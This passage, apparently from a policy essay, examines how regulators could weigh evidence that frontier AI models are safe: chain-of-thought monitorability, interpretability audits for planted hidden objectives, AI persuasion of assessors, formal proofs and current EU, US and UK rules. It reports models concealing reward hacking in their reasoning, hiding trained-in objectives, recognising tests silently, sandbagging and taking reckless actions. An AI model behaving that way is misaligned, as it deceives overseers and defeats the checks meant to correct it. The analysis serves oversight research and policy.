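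A developer can damage this kind of evidence by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, also affected the model's written reasoning. No released model came from the run. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

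| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Hacking-related words in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, so the pressure probably caused the decline. An assessor who read only the reasoning would have seen what looked like a large improvement while the model's behaviour was getting worse.

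At the start of the run, 11.2 per cent of hacks came with clean reasoning. Assuming that the model never mentions hacking when it solves a task honestly, honest solutions were about 9 times as likely as hacks to come with clean reasoning. By the end, they were less than 3 times as likely. A rule of legal proof written at the start would have kept giving clean reasoning its original weight.

A minimum-evidence rule that required clean reasoning might do even more harm, because it would reward developers for deliberately training the reasoning to look clean. A regulator that wants to use visible reasoning should instead require evidence that developers have not trained it this way. It should also ask how often the reasoning reveals misbehaviour that researchers have planted.

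Developers may be able to restore some of the lost value. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. This improved monitoring in all three models they tried it on, each of which had become harder to monitor through its reasoning. If the method works on frontier models, listing visible reasoning as admissible evidence could give developers a reason to use it. The regulator would still need to keep measuring monitorability, because in this case a reassuring finding and a worrying one were about nine months apart.

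### Persuading the assessor

An assessor who is free to weigh evidence can start discounting a model's visible reasoning as soon as a finding casts doubt on it. But that freedom also means the developer has more to gain by influencing the assessor than by gaming the test.

AI has made persuasion easier. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective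 as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the quantity of text it produces. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

This does not show that AI can persuade an expert assessor that a dangerous model is safe. The participants were not judging technical evidence, and their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, whereas an assessor has months and can rerun a test. The AI's lead was also smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0, so knowledge probably offers only partial protection. Hackenburg and colleagues mention auditors among the people whose judgement a misaligned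 AI system might try to influence.

The finding about quantity may well apply to safety cases, because a developer can now produce a thousand fluent pages for very little money. A reader who cannot check them all may take the volume as a sign of care. In the earlier example, the assessor was 92.3 per cent confident after exhibits A and B, less than three points below the standard of proof, so a small unearned gain in confidence would have secured approval. A regulator can set a page limit and require every claim to point to a specific result. It can also have its own AI system argue against the case, so that the assessor hears both sides, more as in a trial.

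### Experts, capture and first impressions

Assessors also depend on experts, and the developer often chooses them. It can select Exhibit D, the signed opinion that the model is safe, just as it can select a test result. Suppose each of 50 qualified experts has a 5 per cent chance of endorsing an unsafe model. If the developer asks all of them and they judge independently, the chance that at least one will endorse it is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 per cent. An assessor who sees only that endorsement therefore learns almost nothing. A regulator can prevent this by choosing the expert itself, as German civil courts normally do.

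That is harder when most of the people who understand a method work for the developer. The team that produced an interpretability finding like exhibit C may need to explain it, and the assessor may not know what to ask. Over time this dependence can lead to regulatory capture, where officials come to serve the industry they oversee. Officials may hope for a job at one of its companies, but they may also have heard only the industry's view of every problem.

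Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The American aviation regulator had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees. A congressional inquiry concluded in 2020 that some of those employees had failed to pass on important information, and that the regulator's managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

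Regulatory capture is not limited to open judgement, since it has also occurred in aviation, which has detailed rules. A captured regulator can add an easy test to a closed list of admissible evidence, and every developer will then benefit. But developers' competitors and critics can read a published list and object to it. A lenient judgement about one confidential file is much harder to detect, especially if the standard is vague.

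Current company policies show how vague such standards can be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from other high-risk industries and gave them scores from 8 to 34 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important actions, including pausing development, and this wording limits what a regulator can verify. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so their standards could all decline together. An assessor who adopted similar wording could approve almost any model without clearly breaking a rule.

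Expectations can bias even honest, independent assessors. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for an existing belief, helps explain how three organisations overlooked the fire risk in the Nimrod. In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched years earlier in real casework. The examiners did not recognise the prints, and the researchers told them that the pair came from a notorious misidentification. Four of the five no longer reported a match. The sample was small, but each examiner had looked at the same prints both times, with only the background story changed.

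A safety case opens with the claim that the system is safe, so the assessor reads that claim before seeing any evidence. To counter this, part of the assessment team could score the red-team logs before reading the developer's conclusions. The team could later compare its judgment with those scores to see how much the developer's account had changed its view.

### A panel of language models

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), proposes replacing some human judgement with AI. It adapts the Delphi method, in which experts estimate a probability separately, see a summary of one another's reasons, and then revise their estimates. Language models would replace the experts and estimate how likely each basic claim in a safety case is to be true. The paper describes this approach as reproducible and potentially more transparent than human estimates,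 but presents it as an idea that deserves more investigation.

A panel of language models has no career to protect, and an outsider could run it again, but a reproducible estimate can still be wrong. Language models learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes. If the errors of ten panel members have a correlation of 0.8, their average is only about as informative as 1.2 independent estimates, so agreement among them would be much weaker evidence than it appears.

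A developer could also try out drafts of its safety case on the panel before submitting one. If each draft of a weak case has a 10 per cent chance of passing, ten sufficiently different drafts have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one pass, the same as with repeated tests. Keeping the panel's membership secret would make this harder, but it would also stop outsiders from reproducing the result. If the panel included the developer's own models, the assessor would be relying on the developer's products to evaluate its safety case.

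Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven parts, all of which had to be true. For 95 per cent confidence in the whole fragment, each part needed about 99.3 per cent. At 99.9 per cent, a more suitable standard for a catastrophic risk, each part would need almost 99.99 per cent. Probably no panel, human or AI, can distinguish 99.3 from 99.99 per cent when estimating something as uncertain as future misuse.

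A panel of language models therefore seems more useful for finding objections than for producing the probability that decides a case. An assessor can check an objection against the evidence, even if the model that raised it is unreliable. Barrett and colleagues also recommend outside "safety-case red-teamers" to find flaws in the developer's reasoning, and language models could help them. A regulator should test the panel on safety cases for models with known faults before giving its probabilities any weight.

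### What each approach invites

Fixed categories can resist one common form of gaming, in which a developer runs many tests and reports only the passes. Suppose an unsafe model has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing each run. If the developer can choose among five kinds of test and run each ten times, the model has a 99.5 per cent chance of passing at least once. A rule that names one test and allows one registered run reduces that chance to 10 per cent. Under open judgement, the developer can still pick from many tests and runs unless the assessor asks what else it tried.

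Fixed categories do little to stop developers from manufacturing the evidence the rule names. Developers can train a system to pass the required tests, and the rule keeps admitting evidence after it has lost its value. A trick that works once can work for every application until the regulator changes the list. Under open judgment, developers can submit selective evidence, recruit friendly experts and put pressure on officials, but they have to succeed with each new assessor, at least while the assessors remain independent of one another.

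Abuses of open judgement are probably harder to discover than abuses of fixed categories. A regulator can expose a gamed benchmark by writing new questions, but it may not learn that its assessors trust a company too much until something goes wrong, as happened with the 737 MAX.

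## How each approach treats new evidence

Capability evaluations and visible reasoning lose value as developers and models adapt to them, so a regulator will keep needing new kinds of evidence. Interpretability and machine-checked proofs have both advanced quickly since 2025. An assessor could use interpretability findings to judge whether a model has a hidden objective, but nobody knows how often those findings are right. Machine-checked proofs are almost never wrong, but they usually settle a much narrower question than whether a model is safe.

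### How researchers look inside a model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent.

The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers collect the activations for, say, a thousand harmful requests and a thousand harmless ones, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. The formula estimates which group a new request belongs to. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really boring technique" that works. But researchers can only use a probe to detect something they have thought of and have examples of, and nobody has a thousand examples of a real hidden objective.

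A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labelled examples, to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers look at which texts activate each feature and label it accordingly, for example "flattery" or "concealment". In principle, this can show them something they were not looking for. The labels are only interpretations, though, and a "concealment" feature might also activate when the model reads a spy novel.

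In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations while it is running and see whether its behaviour changes. This gives better evidence of cause than a probe, which may detect something that merely accompanies the behaviour. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet detected that it was being tested, where a simple intervention worked better than more complex methods.

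### An audit with a known answer

To test whether these tools can detect a hidden objective, researchers need a model known to have one. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built such a model for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught it that the system scoring its answers in training had 52 odd biases, such as rating recipes higher if they contained chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that it had only read about. Further training taught it not to reveal what it was doing.

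Four teams who did not know the objective then had three days to find it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer can, and failed.

The result suggests that an outside auditor needs more access than a customer has, but it does not show which part of the extra access mattered. In a later online exchange, Marks acknowledged that simply searching the training data by meaning had also done well in this game, so the data may have helped the teams more than the model's internals did.

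AI agents have since played the same game. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

One planted objective is a small test, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The most successful tool had a second AI model write many varied passages for the target to continue, which raised the success rate to 58 per cent without using the target's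 internals.

Tools that used a model's internals helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The rate stayed at about 34 per cent on models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model.

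Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce the right clue without helping the agent. The agent sometimes hardly used the tool, and sometimes could not pick out the clue or draw the right conclusion from it. A regulator should therefore measure how often the whole audit succeeds when run by the people or agents who will carry it out.

### Doubts about the methods

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. They wanted to recognise harmful requests disguised by tricks that had not appeared in the training examples. They expected a probe that relied on a few meaningful features from a sparse autoencoder to be less easily misled by accidental patterns than an ordinary probe. The ordinary probe did better and needed little compute. The team decided to lower the priority of research on sparse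 autoencoders.

Marks argued that this was a poor test because it mainly measured whether a classifier works better when it uses only a few concepts, so even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not have beaten an ordinary probe. One of the Google researchers replied that this was only one of several failures that had changed the team's mind.

Other tests support the Google team. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods did about as well on several tasks where sparse autoencoders had looked promising. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data with known true features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of them. Real activations may behave differently, but a tool that misses most features is a poor basis for claiming that a particular feature is absent.

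In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argues more broadly that some hopes for interpretability rest on holding it to a lower standard than behavioural tests. Interpretability tools make errors too, and when they find no deception, he asks, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" Many researchers, once including Nanda, have thought that a deceptive model could say whatever its overseers wanted to hear, but that faking its thoughts would be much harder. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also hoped that looking inside models might let developers block every jailbreak systematically.

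He expects neither interpretability nor behavioural tests to make safeguards against superintelligence highly reliable, which he tentatively defines as a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. He is unsure about this, partly because AI systems may soon do the research themselves. He still wants developers to use interpretability, because its mistakes should differ from those of behavioural tests.

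One commenter argued that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be deceptive. Another answered that explanations so far had accounted for at most 20 to 50 per cent of even the small parts of a model they covered. On current evidence the second commenter is right, so the proposal does not help an assessor yet.

In a better reply, a commenter suggested that behavioural tests look strong in research because nobody has polished the research models' answers. Companies train their products to sound friendly, so a product's internals may be more reliable evidence than its answers. This reply is stronger now than in 2025, when Nanda considered reading a model's visible reasoning a more promising first step. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives the decline of such reasoning as a reason for Anthropic's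 team to monitor internals directly. But Lindsey also reports that the team has moved away from its old goal of fully understanding models, which fits Nanda's argument.

### Finding a problem and finding none

Anthropic's 2026 publications report several problems found through interpretability. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method in which one copy of a model puts its activations into words and another rebuilds the activations from that description. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, researchers used this method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they confirmed the cases by other methods. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that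 its internals indicated it was "aware that these actions are transgressive".

An assessor can use findings like these even if the method misses most problems, because the assessor can check each finding separately. They can look for the behaviour in new situations, search the training data for its origin, or intervene on the feature and see what changes. These checks will probably expose a false alarm.

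An assessment that finds no problems gives the assessor nothing to follow up, but a model's actual behaviour can quickly change a reassuring assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four arguments that its models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that the company does not know about. One is that its alignment assessment, which includes interpretability work, makes such misalignment unlikely. The others rely on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, and details of how the company trained the models in question. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company now rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low, because of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

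The table shows how strongly a clean result for exhibit C would support the claim that the model is safe, given the published success rates. It assumes that the method finds nothing in 95 per cent of safe models, and that exhibits A and B have already brought the odds of safety to 12 to 1.

| Audit | Share of planted behaviours it finds | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Probability that the model is safe |
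|---|---|---|---|
| One agent in the hidden-objective game | 13% | 1.1 | 92.9% |
| Many agents in the same game, pooled | 42% | 1.6 | 95.2% |
| AuditBench agent with chat only | 35.5% | 1.5 | 94.6% |
| AuditBench agent with the best tool | 58% | 2.3 | 96.4% |
| The same agent and tool, on the easiest group of models | 86.6% | 7.1 | 98.8% |

With a 95 per cent standard of proof, the assessor would refuse the model after two of these audits and approve it after the other three. The last two rows describe the same agent with the same tool and differ only in how the researchers planted the behaviour and trained the models to hide it. Nobody knows which of these two groups a model with a real hidden objective would resemble.

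Even these figures overstate what the audits add, because the audits consisted largely of talking to the model and so overlap with the red-team report in exhibit B. If B had already caught everything the AuditBench agent could find by chatting, the audits would add only the benefit of the internal tools. Those tools cut the agent's misses from 59.8 to 53.1 per cent in the group where they helped, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.13, which would leave the assessor at 93.1 per cent. The agent could also take for granted that every model had something to find, which an auditor of a real model cannot do.

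A report that the model does have a hidden objective is much stronger evidence than a report that it does not. If the best tool finds 58 per cent of planted behaviours and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe models, a positive finding divides the odds that the model is safe by about 12, from 12 to 1 down to roughly even. The 5 per cent is a guess, because AuditBench contains no safe models and its agent must always make ten guesses. A higher rate of false alarms would weaken the finding, but the assessor can still investigate whether this particular alarm is false.

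### Exhibit C under four rules

A closed list written in 2024 might have left out interpretability findings, and the assessor would then refuse the model, wrongly if the method was good. If the list had instead named sparse autoencoders, then the leading method, the assessor would still be admitting sparse autoencoder studies after the Google team lost confidence in the method, while excluding the natural language autoencoders that appeared in May 2026. A broader entry such as "interpretability" would last longer, as broad categories did when courts in China and Indonesia began receiving electronic data, but experts disagree about what it covers. Marks, for example, does not count a probe as interpretability if researchers use it only to sort inputs.

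A closed list causes a worse error when the new evidence points to danger. Suppose strong behavioural evidence has already met the standard of proof, and researchers then find a hidden objective by an unlisted method. An assessor bound by the list would still have to approve the model. The assessor would also have to ignore proof that the model had recognised the capability evaluations as tests, and continue to give their results full weight. A regulator that uses a closed list should therefore apply it only to evidence of safety and accept evidence of danger in any form.

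Auditing methods meet only some of the *Daubert* factors. Researchers have tested the methods on models with planted behaviours and published the results, including unfavourable ones. But error rates vary enormously, there is no accepted standard for how long auditors must search, and experts disagree about how to interpret an audit that finds nothing. An assessor applying these factors would probably exclude the claim that the model has no hidden objective. The assessor could admit a narrower claim, for instance that a specified search found nothing and that the same search detects 58 per cent of planted behaviours.

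This approach would probably reject some safe models while experts still disagreed. It could also approve a dangerous model if the behaviours planted in the trial models were easier to find than a real one. The regulator should supply the test models, because a developer choosing its own would have an incentive to pick easy ones. The set should include models heavily trained not to confess, since the best tool in AuditBench lost most of its advantage on the most resistant models.

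Free evaluation works well for a positive finding, which the assessor can check and then use to reconsider the other exhibits. When the result is clean, one careful assessor could use the figures in the table to settle on a ratio of 1.1 and refuse the model, while another could settle on 7 and approve it. Neither could easily show that the other was wrong. The likely error is approving a dangerous model, because a detailed study of a model's "thoughts" sounds more conclusive than a miss rate of 42 per cent justifies. Requiring written reasons would help if the assessor had to include the miss rate.

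The effect of a minimum-evidence rule depends on what evidence it requires. If it required only an outside red-team report, C would be optional, and the assessor would weigh it freely. If it required a clean interpretability finding, a weak method would satisfy it, and the assessor might have to refuse an honest developer whose better method raised a false alarm.

A third version seems better. The regulator could require the audit without requiring a clean result, and make the developer submit everything the auditors found, along with their success rate at finding planted objectives. It could also require that auditors have access to the weights and the training data, as the three successful teams did. An access requirement will probably go out of date more slowly than a requirement to use any particular method. The main drawback is that a small developer with a safe model might be refused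 because it could not find qualified auditors.

### Machine-checked proofs

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument written in a formal language, such as Lean or Rocq. A small program called a checker accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions and from stated assumptions, called axioms. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it does not matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the AI can try again.

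Until recently, such proofs about software were too expensive for most uses. Experts spent years on the proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification firm, and Claude also found bugs that others had missed for years.

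The proofs built on existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 of these test programs and show that each exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. A file of that size has more than 500 million bits, so there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs, and testing could never try them all.

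*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for one project. No assessor could read that much, but none needs to, because a proof checker can check the proofs. The checker's result doesn't depend on length or style, whereas a developer can overwhelm an assessor with persuasive text.

A fixed weight suits a proved statement, because a theorem that has passed the checker is true under its assumptions, regardless of who wrote it or what else is in the file. Savigny's objection to legal proof therefore does not apply. The regulator could tell assessors to accept the statement without weighing it again, and two assessors who ran the checker would get the same answer. Free evaluation would only add the risk that an assessor distrusts a sound proof.

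The regulator still needs conditions for granting this weight, because the author of a proof can add axioms that the checker accepts without proof. When the Ethereum Foundation reviewed a published proof about a system for verifying computations, it listed the proof's unproven assumptions, including the correctness of the authors' own translation of a chip's official specification and of certain lookup tables. By contrast, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude's proof of the theorem used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that a separate program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library of mathematics. A regulator could require checks of both the axioms and the statement for every proof.

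Comparing statements is harder for software because there is usually no agreed text to compare with. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that a proof checker cannot determine whether the mathematical description matches the real program or whether the proved statement expresses what people want. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in showing that it takes expertise, but their examples are convincing.

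In one example, researchers gave an AI system a deliberately false step to translate into Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45. The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number makes 3^x equal to 5, and anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false step became provable. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent that got 89.5 per cent of graduate-level mathematical statements past Lean's automatic checks, although only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original.

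Anthropic's proofs are about compiled code, which is closer to what a computer runs than a description rewritten by hand. They still rely on a mathematical model of the chip and the operating system. The property they establish is also modest, since a program that ignored its input and quit at once would never crash and so would meet the same standard.

Suppose the developer in the running example adds an exhibit E, a proof that the software confining its model has no memory errors. The assessor should treat the absence of memory errors as settled. But the model might still get out if an engineer connected the system to the internet by mistake, or if the model persuaded someone to give it a password. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure that memory errors are the only way out, the proof alone cannot justify much more than 80 per cent confidence that the model is confined. A rule that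 gave exhibit E a fixed weight as evidence of confinement would obscure the difference between confidence in the proof and confidence in confinement.

The gap is wider for the model itself. Nobody has written a mathematical definition of "will not cause catastrophic harm", so there is no theorem to prove, however good AI becomes at writing proofs. A developer can always prove a weaker property instead and describe it in reassuring words.

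Someone therefore still has to judge whether the proved statement captures safety. The regulator can make that judgement easier by having people independent of the developer write the statement, or at least approve it, before anyone tries to prove it. It can also test the statement on deliberately broken versions of the software, for example one that leaves an internet connection open. If a broken version still satisfies the statement, the statement is too weak, and the assessor can see this without understanding the proof.

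## What AI laws and company policies now require as evidence

The European Union and California both let frontier AI developers rely on any evidence they consider relevant, including interpretability findings and proofs, and neither fixes how much weight each piece of evidence gets. They differ in the minimum evidence they require, how reliable it must be, and what officials can do if they find it unconvincing.

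### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The duties apply to any company that has used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

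At a minimum, the Act requires developers to evaluate their models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. The capability evaluations (Exhibit A) and the red-team report (Exhibit B) are therefore roughly what the law already requires, although the Act does not require an outside red team.

A code of practice fills in the details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Signatories must assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code lists suitable methods, such as benchmarks, red-teaming and experiments on how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, but developers can use others.

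The code also partly addresses whether evaluations are reliable. Evaluations must be rigorous enough for others to reproduce, and developers must try to prevent models from underperforming on purpose. Testers need adequate time, staff and computing power, and the code recommends giving them at least 20 business days with the model before release. Where security allows, they may also need access to the model's activations and a version with few safeguards. An auditor looking for a hidden objective would need much the same access. But the code sets no maximum error rate, so a method that misses most of the hidden objectives planted to test it could still count as evidence.

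Developers must also have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test each new model. A developer that searches early and finds nobody suitable may go ahead without them if it accounts for the extra uncertainty. This exception protects a small company from being refused because it couldn't find an evaluator, but it also weakens the minimum requirement.

The requirement also does not apply if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. One criterion in the code is whether the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks. A model that hid its abilities could therefore be exempt from the outside tests most likely to detect this.

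The developer then writes a model report for the AI Office. It must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random choice makes it harder to show only favorable examples, though a developer could still leave out a whole evaluation run.

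The code leaves the standard of proof largely to the developer, which sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them. Two companies with the same evidence could therefore reach opposite decisions and both comply with the code.

Meta declined to sign the code. A company that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's and explaining the gaps. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. British workplace law gives its codes of practice a similar role.

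The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to run evaluations matters most for countering selective evidence, because the Commission's AI Office doesn't have to rely on what the developer submits.

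A developer has to submit its report by the time it releases the model but does not need to wait for approval, so this is still not a licensing system. If the AI Office finds the report weak, people will probably already be using the model. If they can download the weights, ordering the developer to withdraw the model will achieve little.

### The state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used at least 10^26 operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" subjects including risk assessment, the use of third parties and the security of model weights. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which third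 parties were involved.

California requires a developer to describe its "approaches" but does not specify what they must be. Once the developer publishes its framework, it can be fined up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. In effect, the state enforces whatever rule of evidence each company writes for itself. A developer that promised an outside red-team report for every model would be bound by a minimum-evidence rule, though promising only to "consider" such a report would commit it to almost nothing.

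Fines for broken promises give a cautious legal department a reason to prefer vague wording, and are unlikely to make the promises more specific. Stelling and colleagues found plenty of vague wording in company policies in 2025.

SB 53 does more to discourage companies from leaving out unfavourable evidence. It penalises false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Kodama and Chen add that it protects employees responsible for assessing such risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. An employee who knew of a suppressed red-team report could therefore challenge the developer's safety case, which usually has no opponent.

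Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. A model deceptively undermining its developer's controls counts as an incident unless it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke deception. Some exception like this is sensible, because without one the developers who test most carefully would file the most reports. But it also means the state may not learn, through incident reports, of one of the clearest warnings a developer could find before release.

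New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is quite similar to California's law but requires more detailed frameworks and cuts the usual reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. Illinois has also passed a law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such disclosure helps outsiders criticise a safety case, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for deciding whether the case succeeds.

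### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), that version required model cards (published descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks and independent audits, with duties that varied by developer size. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. Independent verification organisations would examine the models, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards and so does not specify what evidence would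 suffice. Verifiers could disagree about that, and a developer able to choose among them would have a reason to look for the most lenient.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also rely on independent verifiers, and would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill specifies who checks a model and who approves it, but they mention no kind or amount of evidence that would earn approval. Without such a standard, the regulator would decide how much weight to give the evidence, like a judge under free evaluation, and developers could learn what was enough only from earlier decisions.

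The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used internally or released. The models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, so whoever wrote the standards would decide what evidence is sufficient. The Commerce Secretary could also block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Embedded evaluators would see failed tests as well as successful ones, which would address selective evidence more directly than any rule about what a developer must submit. They might also come to see problems the way the company does, a risk that the 737 MAX illustrates. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately, so the Secretary could stop a model before anyone had published the standards it was supposed to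 meet.

The executive branch has acted without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. This requirement specifies who must review the evidence, but a minimum-evidence rule would need more, because a developer could comply by hiring an auditor and giving them little access.

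### Britain's missing requirements

Britain has no law on frontier AI safety, and so none that requires developers to give the government evidence before releasing a model. AISI tests many models before release, but by agreement with the companies, and has said it does not seek to mandate requirements.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November that this was not enough. It pointed out that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about the model's safety. METR's disagreement with Anthropic about the quality of its evidence ended harmlessly because METR accepted the conclusion. If an official tester had rejected the conclusion, British law would have given it no way to act on that.

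The committee also found that Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Until someone does, a developer could submit all four exhibits under a rule requiring evidence before release, and an assessor would still not know how much risk the exhibits had to rule out.

The committee suggests, among other measures, a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Such a general duty would resemble the one in the 1974 workplace act, which leaves the choice of evidence to the employer. The government has not committed itself. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told the committee in September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

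### Anthropic's retreat from preset tests

Anthropic has tried both fixed categories of evidence and open expert judgment in its own rules. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, records the changes since the first version in September 2023. That version relied on evaluations specified in advance and also set details of method, such as using 1 per cent of computing power to draw out a model's abilities.

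The company dropped prespecified tests in version 2.0 (October 2024) and instead required an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. It reasoned that predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it departed from the letter of its policy in the first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days late, and the extra time improved them. It replaced placeholder tasks named in the policy with tasks it thought better, which might have required a formal amendment. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. This was more than a technicality, because evaluations without those techniques are weaker evidence of safety, though the company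 judged the risk to be low.

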